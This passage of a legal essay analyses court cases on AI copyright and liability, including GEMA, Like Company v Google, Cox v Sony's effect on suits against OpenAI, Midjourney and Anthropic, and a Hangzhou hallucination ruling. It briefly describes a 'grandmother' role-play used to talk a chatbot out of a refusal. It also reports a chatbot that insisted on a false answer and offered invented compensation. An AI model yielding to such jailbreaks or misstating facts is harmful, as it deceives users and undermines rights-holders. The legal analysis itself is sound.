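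Steering is hard to define. In the Suno case, the court described it as using evaluative or suggestive prompts to push the model towards a particular result. In the OpenAI case, it focused more on who had supplied the content. Both descriptions fit the riddle, in which OpenAI pushed the model and supplied the words.

The two descriptions give different answers when a user talks a chatbot out of a refusal, say by asking it to play a grandmother who sings a certain song at bedtime. The user has worked hard to get the lyric but has supplied none of it. The second description gives the better answer, because the words still come from the model. Under the first, each refusal that a provider trained into its model would make the provider less likely to be held liable, since users would have to work harder to get a copy. That would reward providers for good guardrails, but it might leave the songwriter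 with only an anonymous user to sue.

GEMA's prompts to Suno are a borderline case. Suno had trained its model on recordings linked to their lyrics, titles and genres, and GEMA entered all three. This resembles giving a language model the first half of a passage to complete. The prompts left only the music open, so if GEMA had sued over the lyrics, it would have supplied the entire work itself.

Being treated as an intermediary would not help a provider much. In both cases, the court also considered the criteria for intermediary liability as an alternative and found that OpenAI and Suno met them. Both companies controlled how their models were trained and how they worked. OpenAI had known about memorisation since 2021, and the court did not require Suno to have known about particular songs.

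Steering also matters less for the claim over the weights. If a model has memorised a song, it contains a copy whether or not an ordinary user can get it out. The court said in the OpenAI case that a copy still counts if only an expert with full access to the weights could make it perceptible. Steering does affect the proof, because an output like the answer to OpenAI's riddle proves nothing about the weights. The songwriter would need other evidence, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of the lyric. Anyone can measure these if the developer has published the weights; otherwise, the songwriter depends on whatever access the developer or the court allows.

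## Like Company v. Google at the EU Court of Justice

Like Company v. Google is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court. It is about answers that a chatbot writes from news articles it has retrieved, whereas the GEMA cases were about works that a model had memorised. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November 2026 that such an answer can infringe a news publisher's rights, and that the chatbot's provider can be responsible.

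### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals. One of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertising. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the site reported on 21 July 2023 that the singer Kozsó had dreamed for more than 20 years of bringing freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake.

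Someone later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the site's article about the plan. Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It added that some critics feared the dolphins would not adapt and the construction would harm the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

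Like Company sued Google in a Hungarian regional court, alleging that Google had trained Gemini on its articles and reused them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about answers.

The dolphin summary is weak evidence that Gemini read the article, because the prompt already mentioned Kozsó, the dolphins and the lake. A model could have invented the rest without seeing the page. But Google had explained that the chatbot collects data from the Google Search database. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, Gemini almost certainly worked from the live website rather than from training on the article. Szpunar also presumed that Gemini had used Like Company's articles to answer users.

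### What the press publishers' right protects

Like Company relies on the press publishers' right rather than on copyright in its articles. The EU created this right in Article 15 of a 2019 directive. It allows a publisher established in the EU to stop online services from reproducing its press publications or making them available to the public.

The press publishers' right belongs to the publisher and protects its investment in producing the publication, whereas copyright normally belongs first to the journalist. The right is also much narrower than copyright. It lasts only two years, does not cover hyperlinks or very short extracts, and applies only to online use by "information society service providers", such as search engines and chatbots. Individuals who use an article privately do not infringe the right.

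The Court clarified the press publishers' right in May 2026, in a case that Meta had brought against Italy's communications regulator. Rosati (2026) explains in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law* that publishers must be able to prohibit a use, not merely receive payment for it. The Court also held that the right applies only where the service itself uses the publication. For chatbots, this means that if the user, rather than the service, reuses the article, the publisher has no claim under this right against anyone.

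### Why Szpunar set the training questions aside

Szpunar advised the Court to declare both training questions inadmissible as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. In any case, he does not consider training an online use of a press publication, the only kind of use the right covers. A judge had raised the risk of memorisation at the hearing in March. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reported that Google's lawyer could not completely rule it out for such systems, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

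Szpunar discussed training anyway, for completeness. He warned at the start of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) that his views on the hypothetical questions were sometimes provisional. He considers that training involves copying protected works, but that the EU's text and data mining exception generally permits it.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes how Szpunar reads the exception's two conditions. Lawful access rules out taking works from obvious pirate sites or bypassing technical protection. Rightsholders can reserve their rights with robots.txt, a file listing which pages bots may fetch, or with Google's setting, Google-Extended. Szpunar thought a sentence in a website's terms of use might also be enough, if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

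In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) take the more permissive view that training is not reproduction at all. If they are right, a developer does not need the exception or have to meet its conditions, and so has less reason to respect an opt-out.

Szpunar, like the Munich court, examined the trained model separately from the copies made before and during training. The Munich court had held that the exception does not cover songs that remain in a trained model. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice on admissibility, they will not rule on either stage, leaving the Munich disputes for another case.

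After the hearing, Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, objected to questions in which Szpunar seemed to treat training and outputs as a single act. Szpunar later kept the two separate, which may have reassured Guadamuz.

### Two ways an answer can infringe

A chatbot may make technical copies of an article while retrieving and processing it, and its answer may be another copy. Szpunar would find that the publisher's reproduction right is infringed in either of two situations.

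One is unlawful access, such as when a chatbot bypasses a paywall or a block against bots. On this reasoning, the wording of the answer should not matter. If a chatbot bypasses a paywall and reports only one fact from the article, the publisher can still object to the copy the chatbot made in the process.

The other is an answer that recognisably follows the article's expression, and does so closely enough that the user no longer needs the original. Rijo notes that paraphrasing does not automatically make an answer lawful. A chatbot could freely report that Kozsó has wanted to bring dolphins to the lake for more than 20 years. Its legal position would be much weaker if it retold a long feature scene by scene, with the same comparisons in the same order and only the words changed. Bonadio and Guadamuz argue that short paraphrased summaries fall outside the right. Szpunar's test would probably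 allow most of these too, but because they contain little of the article's expression, not because they are paraphrases.

Chatbots may still repeat the facts in an article, even if the publisher loses a reader as a result. Szpunar reasons that the right protects the investment in an article and does not give publishers a monopoly over the news. But someone who learns everything from a list of facts has as little reason to visit the site and see its advertisements as someone who reads a close copy. Short local news items consist mostly of facts, so the right gives a site like balatonkornyeke.hu little protection against losing traffic to chatbots. A magazine that publishes long features would benefit more.

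The right of making available has a higher threshold. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar would generally find this right infringed when an article's expression is systematically recognisable in the chatbot's answers to questions about the article. A publisher would therefore have to test the chatbot repeatedly, because one close copy would not be enough. The Munich court rejected GEMA's similar claim against Suno because it could take up to 176 prompts to produce a match.

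Rijo reports that Like Company's own example does not appear to meet Szpunar's test. The false details in Gemini's answer probably helped Google here, because describing a pool that the article never mentioned does not reproduce the article. Anyone harmed by such details would have to rely on the law on false statements instead. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents the opinion as a defeat for Google. That is fair for the general rule, since Google had hoped for broader freedom to reuse open articles, but Google could still win this case.

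### Whether the provider or the user reuses the article

The Hungarian court also asked whether a chatbot's provider reproduces an article when a user enters an instruction that matches or refers to the article's text and the chatbot then displays some or all of the article.

Szpunar answers that the provider is responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model or if the provider lacks appropriate measures against such use. Cornelißen describes these measures as the precautions one can expect of a careful operator. The Court used a similar standard in its 2021 YouTube judgment, when it considered whether a video platform was itself responsible for infringing films and music that users uploaded.

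A service that advertised newspaper articles without a subscription would clearly meet the business-model condition. A general chatbot is harder to classify. It makes more sense to ask whether the business depends on getting round paywalls or closely copying articles than whether the chatbot retrieves news. If retrieving news were enough, every provider of a chatbot that does so would be responsible, whatever precautions it took. Szpunar's remarks support this reading. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, reports that Szpunar thought Google seemed to have put appropriate measures in place, which would hardly have been worth saying if Gemini's business model already made Google responsible.

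The test suits unlawful access, because the user asks a question but the provider decides whether its bot respects a paywall. Close copying can depend more on the user. Google told the Hungarian court that Gemini can return an altered version of an article that a user has put into the prompt. The user has then supplied the expression and may also have asked for a light rewrite, so the provider has a better argument that the reuse is not its own. The dolphin prompt, however, identified an article but contained none of its text.

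Szpunar's test is more generous to careful providers than the Munich court's approach in the GEMA cases. The Munich court asked who controlled the model, and did not consider whether OpenAI had been careless until it decided on damages. Szpunar considers precautions earlier, when deciding whether the provider is responsible for the use. A provider with adequate safeguards might therefore avoid an order to stop as well as damages. Szpunar's approach is closer to the Hangzhou court's reasoning in the second Ultraman case, although that court was applying contributory liability.

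If a close copy gets past adequate safeguards and the provider is not responsible, the publisher bears the loss, because it cannot use this right against a private user either. The article's copyright owner might still have a copyright claim, but Like Company did not bring one.

The outcome would therefore depend heavily on which measures count as appropriate. A provider that uses retrieval can reasonably be expected to do more than one whose model has memorised a text, because its software has access to the original article when it writes the answer and can compare the two before the user sees anything. Cornelißen suggests such a comparison, along with instructions not to quote and limits on the length of borrowed passages. A filter that checks only for identical wording would still miss a close paraphrase.

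### Whether publishers can refuse

Google argued that a publisher that leaves articles open to everyone implicitly consents to their use by chatbots. Szpunar disagreed. Google uses the same bots to index websites for its search engine and to fetch pages for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may affect how its site appears in search results. Leaving the site open is therefore weak evidence of consent.

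Yet Szpunar also concluded that his interpretation leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel, who writes about competition law, argues that this conclusion conflicts with the point about search. Bargaining strength depends on what each side can do without a deal. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing the search engine that brings it most of its readers, while Google can base its answers on another publisher's articles.

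Schrepel counted 34 points in the opinion that rest on claims about the market, including the claim that chatbot answers may complement the press rather than replace it. The opinion cites no source for 18 of them and no competition authority for any, although five authorities have examined dealings between publishers and AI companies or Google since 2020. Schrepel acknowledges that a claim can be correct without a source and that several of these are standard.

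The objection about bargaining is persuasive for a small site that depends on search traffic, but weaker for a newspaper with many subscribers and exclusive reporting. Publishers would be in a better position if they could refuse retrieval without disappearing from search. A new robots.txt signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect will not make this possible because, Cornelißen reports, it covers only training.

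Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, doubted that the case was suitable for making general rules and urged the Court to be cautious. They considered the facts unclear, distinguished retrieval from the way a model learns, and warned that the case could encourage a licensing economy. Szpunar's advice to leave the training questions unanswered would address part of their concern, but the judges would still have to write a rule for retrieval using an example that probably does not infringe.

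### The judgment to come

The opinion does not bind the Court. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation, and the Court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Rosati reports that the judges substantially endorsed Szpunar's earlier opinion on the same right in the Meta case, which gives some reason to expect them to agree with him here.

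The Court of Justice will interpret EU law, and the Hungarian court will then decide whether Google infringed Like Company's rights. Like Company will probably need better evidence there than the chatbot's response about dolphins.

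## Infringing outputs in US courts after Cox v. Sony

American courts also have to decide whether the provider or the user reproduces a work. If the user does, the claimant usually has to show that the provider contributed to the copying, which became much harder in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided Cox v. Sony. Less than a month later, music publishers suing Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, moved to drop their contributory claim. They now rely on the argument that Anthropic infringes directly.

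### Why Cox was not liable for its customers

Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of American customers, in 2018 because some of those customers were sharing songs illegally. Cox had received 163,148 notices of infringement but had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages, but agreed that Cox was liable for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing.

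The appeals court was applying a test from 1971, when another appeals court held that anyone who knows of infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is liable. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) traces in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* how the Supreme Court came to focus on intent instead. In 1984 it cleared Sony over the Betamax video recorder, which people could use lawfully to record a programme and watch it later. In 2005 it ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster, explaining that selling a product with substantial lawful uses does not prove an intent to cause infringement, but that other evidence can.

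Lower courts kept applying the knowledge test until 25 March 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled for Cox against Sony. All nine justices agreed on the result, and seven joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Under the new rule, a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A claimant can prove this intent by showing that the provider either induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had told its customers not to infringe, though it rarely enforced this, and internet access has substantial lawful uses.

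Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent. But Sotomayor wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", as Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports. She would have left open other ways to prove that a company deliberately helped infringers.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two early rulings, both on motions to dismiss, that suggest how claimants may get around Cox. In Nazemian v. NVIDIA, authors alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA answered that its software toolkit had many lawful uses. The judge looked only at the scripts, which plausibly had no lawful use, and let the claim proceed.

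The other ruling concerned a photographer who had sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices and said Twitter ignored them. The judge distinguished the case from Cox because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This ruling is harder to reconcile with the Supreme Court's rule, because ignoring a notice neither induces infringement nor makes a service useless for anything except infringement. The NVIDIA ruling is a safer guide because it applies one of the two methods of proof the Supreme Court accepted.

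### What remains of the New York Times's contributory claim

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. It filed 100 examples in which GPT-4 reproduced its articles almost word for word, typically when the prompt included the article's opening. OpenAI called these prompts deceptive and said normal users do not use its products this way.

In April 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal district judge in Manhattan, refused to dismiss the newspaper's contributory infringement claim. He found it plausible that users had obtained infringing outputs and that the companies knew or had reason to know it. That would satisfy the knowledge test but not Cox. The ruling still formally stands, but Stein must apply Cox when he next considers the claim.

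The Times therefore needs different evidence. To prove inducement, it would have to show that OpenAI encouraged users to extract articles, for example by advertising ChatGPT as a way to read newspapers without subscribing. Advertising it as a good way to follow the news would hardly be enough. The Times would also struggle to show that OpenAI tailored ChatGPT to infringement, since people use it for many other purposes, including homework and coding. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* reaches the same conclusion about general AI tools that companies do not market or design for infringement.

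Following the NVIDIA ruling, the Times could focus on one feature instead of the whole chatbot. A tool that only fetched articles from behind paywalls would be a good target, but a general browsing tool would not, even if it sometimes returned a paywalled article, because it can also read public pages.

Motions for summary judgment are pending before Stein in the newspapers' and authors' cases. *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives 6 November as the deadline for the last briefs and lists no hearing date. In late October, dozens of outsiders asked to file amicus briefs, according to *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (PayAuthors, 2026). The image company Midjourney backed OpenAI, while some law professors and AI startups backed the authors and publishers. Stein does not appear to have ruled by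 early December.

### Who makes the copy

Cox leaves direct infringement untouched, so claimants have good reason to argue that the provider itself makes the copy.

| Claim against the provider | What the claimant must show | Effect of Cox |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The provider itself copied, displayed or distributed the work | None |
| Contributory | A user infringed, and the provider induced this or tailored its service to it | Knowledge is no longer enough |
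| Vicarious | A user infringed, and the provider could supervise the user and profited directly | Not decided |

Vicarious liability requires a provider to profit from the infringement itself, so a claim may fail even though the provider can block a user's prompts and usually charges a subscription. The appeals court in Cox rejected the vicarious claim because customers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed. Many chatbot subscribers also pay a flat fee.

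Direct infringement in the United States is a form of strict liability, but the provider must have done the copying. Judges call this requirement volitional conduct, a misleading name because it concerns who caused the copy, not what anyone intended. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has said that a claimant can meet the requirement by showing that a service selected the material, instigated the copying, or controlled it beyond simply operating the service.

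The best precedent for AI providers is a 2008 ruling on Cablevision, a cable television company. When a customer pressed a button to record a programme, Cablevision stored the recording on its own servers instead of on a device in the customer's home. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customer made the copy. It distinguished between asking an employee to copy something and giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically.

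An AI provider can argue that its servers, like Cablevision's, carry out users' commands automatically. A claimant can reply that a recorder stores whatever is on television, whereas a model produces the lyric or picture from its own weights. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for roughly that reason. But this reply only partly answers the Cablevision argument, because Cablevision's customers did not supply the programmes either. They only chose which ones to record, much as a ChatGPT user chooses a song by naming it.

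The Cablevision court also noted that the company controlled only which channels it carried, which gave it less control than it would have over video on demand, where it selects the individual films. A developer that trains on billions of web pages may not have selected any particular song, so it looks more like a company choosing channels. A developer that collects film stills to produce good pictures of the characters is more like a video-on-demand service. The training data could therefore help a court decide who made the output, even if the training was lawful.

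Cablevision helps a provider much less when the user has not chosen a work. According to the music publishers' complaint against Anthropic, for example, Claude returned lines from Don McLean's "American Pie" when asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly. The user had asked for a new song and had not mentioned McLean's, so it is difficult to see how the user could have selected his lyric.

The Copyright Office's view that prompts do not control expression helps claimants only indirectly, because a person can cause a copy to be made without controlling its details. For example, someone who asks a print shop for a poster of Yoda chooses the character but does not control how it is drawn.

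### Disney and Universal v. Midjourney

In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles over pictures of characters including Yoda, Darth Vader, Shrek and the Minions. In their complaint, they allege both direct and secondary infringement and call the service a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. The comparison suits their direct claim, because the operator of a vending machine decides what to put inside, even though the customer presses the button. Warner Bros. brought a similar suit in September 2025, and the court has joined the cases.

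Many of the studios' examples came from prompts that named a character. Midjourney can compare the people who enter such prompts to Cablevision's customers. Other prompts did not name a character. For example, Warner Bros. alleged that "classic comic book superhero battle" produced its characters, including Superman and Batman. Outputs from prompts like this are better evidence that Midjourney, and not the user, selected the work.

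Midjourney relies on fair use. It also says that its terms of service make users responsible for respecting copyright, and that people have legitimate reasons to make pictures of famous characters, such as fan art and social commentary. The terms do not bind the studios, but the argument about legitimate uses is stronger. A picture of Shrek in a political cartoon may be lawful even if it closely resembles him, and Midjourney cannot always tell from a prompt how someone will use the picture. But a service that sells pictures of Shrek for any purpose cannot defend all of them by citing the cartoonist's purpose.

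According to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, the studios also allege that similar services use copyright filters and that Midjourney refused to. The studios say that famous characters attract subscribers, and cite Midjourney's marketing and its public Explore page, which shows pictures made by users. They also say that Midjourney's revenue reached $300 million in 2024, all from subscriptions.

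To prove inducement, the studios need evidence beyond the missing filters that Midjourney encouraged people to copy their characters. Advertising that featured the characters would be much stronger evidence. In Grokster, the Supreme Court treated a failure to filter as supporting evidence of intent, but said it could not establish liability alone if the product had substantial lawful uses.

In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to reject the contributory claim without a trial. It argued that the studios had not alleged the affirmative encouragement that inducement requires, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply in August that Cox still allows claims about intentionally promoting infringement. The court does not appear to have decided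 the motion. If Midjourney wins the motion, the direct claim will continue.

The studios have already overcome a similar challenge in their suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. In May 2026 another judge in the same court found that they had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (MLex, *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios*, 2026). The alleged facts fit the inducement rule well. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, MiniMax allegedly showed the studios' characters in its advertising and sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park".

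The MiniMax complaint also addresses who made the copies. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. MiniMax* (2026) reports that the outputs often contained costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompts had not specified. If a user types only a character's name and the picture shows the full costume, the system must have supplied the details. That favours direct liability, although a court following Cablevision could still say that the user chose the character.

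Midjourney must now disclose all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a protocol, agreed by both sides, for copying them into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026)). The data could show whether Midjourney deliberately collected pictures of the characters or merely gathered them along with the rest of the web.

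### Summaries, sequels and news articles

A provider can also face an infringement claim over output that does not repeat the original word for word. In October 2025 Judge Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books. The outputs he discussed were a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for a new sequel to another book in the series that used Martin's characters and setting.

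Stein found that a jury could consider the outputs substantially similar to Martin's work because they used its plot, characters and themes. Copyright can protect these elements of a novel if they are specific enough, since the author invented them. But almost any thorough plot summary also uses these elements, including those on Wikipedia. Stein did not decide whether fair use protects the outputs. A summary that helps someone discuss a book has a much better case for fair use than a ready-made sequel.

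Copyright protects less of a news article because it doesn't cover facts. In April 2025, Stein dismissed a claim over bullet-point summaries of articles by the Center for Investigative Reporting because he found the summaries too different from the originals. Seven months later, Judge Colleen McMahon of the same court reached the opposite result in Advance Local v. Cohere. Publishers including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and The Guardian had filed 75 examples of outputs by Cohere's models, most of which contained passages copied word for word.

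Cohere challenged only the part of the direct infringement claim about summaries. McMahon let that part proceed because some summaries went well beyond the facts, following the articles' structure and style and repeating some of their wording. Szpunar later proposed a similar distinction for European press publishers.

Both rulings concerned similarity, so they do not establish who makes the copy. Cohere may have more difficulty than OpenAI on that question, because its service retrieved articles while answering. A user who asks about yesterday's council meeting does not choose which newspaper's report is used. The software finds one, and the model determines how closely the answer follows it. McMahon also allowed the publishers' contributory claim to continue, but she ruled four months before Cox.

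### How guardrails became evidence of fair use

Outputs also affect whether training was lawful. A developer that copied books for training usually relies on fair use, and courts consider whether it used the books for a new purpose and whether this harmed their market. If the model reproduces the books, the developer will find it harder to claim a new purpose, and readers have less reason to buy them. A filter that blocks such outputs can therefore help the developer defend the copies it made for training.

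Judge William Alsup took this approach in Bartz v. Anthropic in June 2025. He assumed Claude had memorised authors' books, but still held that training on them was fair use. The authors had not alleged that any infringing output reached users, and Anthropic had used filtering software to prevent this. Alsup said the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. He compared the filter to the limits Google placed on its book search, which let people see short snippets but not read a whole book.

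Alsup credited Anthropic for its filter, but his ruling doesn't show how well the filter works. Since the authors made no claim about outputs, neither side had to test it. Alsup also held that Anthropic's separate library of pirated books was not fair use, regardless of what the model produced. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

The evidence in Kadrey v. Meta was better because experts had tested the models. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract text from the authors' books and never obtained more than 50 words at a time. Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that Llama could not reproduce a significant part of the books, so he rejected the argument that it harmed the market for them by repeating their text.

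That finding covers only the books in the case. Cooper and colleagues extracted so much of the first *Harry Potter* book from a Llama model that J. K. Rowling could have presented very different evidence.

The two judges disagreed about outputs that copy nothing. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains that Alsup did not count competition from new, non-infringing text as market harm, whereas Chhabria thought it could count. Guardrails against copying do not address Chhabria's concern, because a model prevented from repeating a romance novel can still write a thousand others that compete with it. The authors suing Meta lost partly because they had not proved such harm.

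The absence of infringing outputs helped the developers in both cases, but neither judge decided that such outputs would make training unlawful. A court could still find the training lawful and order the provider to pay for infringing outputs. The Munich court went further when it applied American law to Suno. It relied on the reproduced songs to reject fair use for the training as well.

### Anthropic's guardrails in Concord v. Anthropic

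Concord v. Anthropic tests what happens when there is evidence of infringing outputs. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023, alleging that Anthropic trained Claude on their songs and that Claude reproduced the lyrics. They asked the court to restrict both training and outputs while the case continued.

Anthropic settled the part about outputs by agreeing to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. The publishers could report failures, and Anthropic would investigate them. That left Judge Eumi Lee to decide only whether to restrict training, which she refused to do in March 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. As in the Getty case, a safeguard removed much of the immediate reason for an order, but the publishers kept their claim over past outputs.

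The guardrails later helped the publishers too. Lee first dismissed their contributory claim because they alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask for lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The publishers amended their complaint, and she let the claim proceed in October 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's later summary of the case, she reasoned that the guardrails analysed prompts and outputs, and so alerted Anthropic when Claude produced copyrighted lyrics.

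Under the old test, a company that checked for infringement could therefore create evidence against itself. Cox largely removes this problem for contributory claims, since knowledge alone no longer creates liability. Records from a filter could still affect damages. Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 499 songs now at issue, the total could range from about $374,000 to almost $75 million. Logs showing that Anthropic saw lyrics getting through and did nothing would help the publishers argue for the higher figure, while logs showing that it quickly fixed the problem would help Anthropic.

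In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed all 499 songs through training and outputs, and that neither was fair use (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). They dropped their contributory and vicarious claims the night before Anthropic filed its own motion in April. Lee moved the hearing from July to October because of the complications (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days*, 2026).

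PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises Anthropic's motion. Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, that the publishers' own agents entered many of the prompts, and that it has long used guardrails and later strengthened them.

Whether the agents' prompts can show infringement depends on who made the copy. If the user did, a publisher's agent was copying the publisher's own song, presumably with permission, so nobody infringed. If Anthropic did, the agent was more like an undercover customer. In 1994 a federal appeals court held a photo lab liable for copying portraits that the copyright owner's investigator had brought in, because the investigator's permission to place the order did not authorize the lab to make the copies. Even then, the agents' prompts would be weak evidence of how often ordinary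 users ask for lyrics, which matters for market harm.

On fair use, Anthropic says it trained on the lyrics only because they were part of a vast amount of web text. It also quotes Universal's statement to investors that there was "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The publishers answer that if Anthropic did not particularly need their lyrics, it had no good reason to copy them. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports their argument that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied them. The outputs are better evidence of what the model can do than of Anthropic's purpose, since models memorise popular texts without anyone intending it.

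EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day. She appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defence, said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, and asked how to divide up the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a second hearing on 30 October she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs.

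The arguments for fair use vary widely between the categories. A complete lyric returned on request replaces a page on a licensed lyrics site, while a few lines quoted in an analysis of the song probably do not. A new song that borrows phrases from several old ones falls in between, depending on how much it takes from each. Lee could therefore accept fair use for the training and the mash-ups but leave the complete lyrics for a trial, where who made the copies would still have to be decided.

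She does not appear to have ruled on fair use by early December. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November a judge dismissed a separate suit by the publishers over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend it. That decision did not settle the dispute over the 499 songs.

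## The Hangzhou false-answer case and the Supreme People's Court's 2026 guidance

Someone misled by a false answer usually has to rely on general negligence rules rather than copyright, because the answer may not copy anything. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which had also decided the second Ultraman case, applied those rules in a case about a chatbot that had invented a university campus, and found for the provider. This was the first Chinese ruling on liability for a hallucination, a false output that a model presents as fact. Nine months later the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance that makes fault the general rule in AI disputes.

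### A campus that did not exist

A man surnamed Liang, a relative of a student taking the university entrance exam, registered for the chatbot in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a particular university, and it described a campus that the university does not have. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus was real and added that he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the answer was wrong. It withdrew the claim only after he gave it the admissions information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the company, which had developed the model and ran the service, for 9,999 yuan.

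Accounts of the case disagree about the dates. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the user's question to early 2025. The June date comes from Song and Wu's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), the most detailed account, which first appeared in the Chinese courts' newspaper. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates the judgment to January 2026. That cannot be right, because the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment, which neither side had appealed, had already taken effect.

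### Why the promise did not bind the company

Under Chinese law, a promise of this kind is binding only if it is a declaration of intent, a statement by which a person or organisation takes on a legal obligation. A model is not a person or an organisation, so the chatbot could not make a binding promise of its own. Liang's better argument was that the company had made the promise through the chatbot.

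The court rejected this argument too. A model cannot legally act as a company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used this one to set or convey its terms, and had never indicated that it would stand behind whatever the model generated. The court also thought that social expectations and business customs did not give Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

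Some people take such offers seriously. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes how an AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and set a date for signing the contract. But nothing about Liang's chatbot suggested that the company used it to settle complaints, and Liang already believed the chatbot was wrong when it made the promise.

Ivy Liang's conclusion that hallucinated promises do not bind providers is too broad. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website to explain refunds is using the model to convey its own terms, and a passenger has much better reason to rely on the answer than the user in the Hangzhou case had. The court's points about purpose and reliance would favour the passenger.

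### Why the court required fault

Under strict product liability, Liang would have had to show a defect, a loss and a causal link, but not that the provider was careless. The court instead classified the chatbot as a service, following the wording of the 2023 Interim Measures, and applied ordinary fault liability.

It gave four reasons. A general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard. The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model will generate. And strict liability might burden providers enough to hold back the industry.

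The point about quality standards is good. An inspector can check whether a kettle leaks, but nobody has an agreed test for a model that answers questions on any subject. The point about control is weaker, because users have even less control than the provider, which knows that its model will sometimes give made-up answers.

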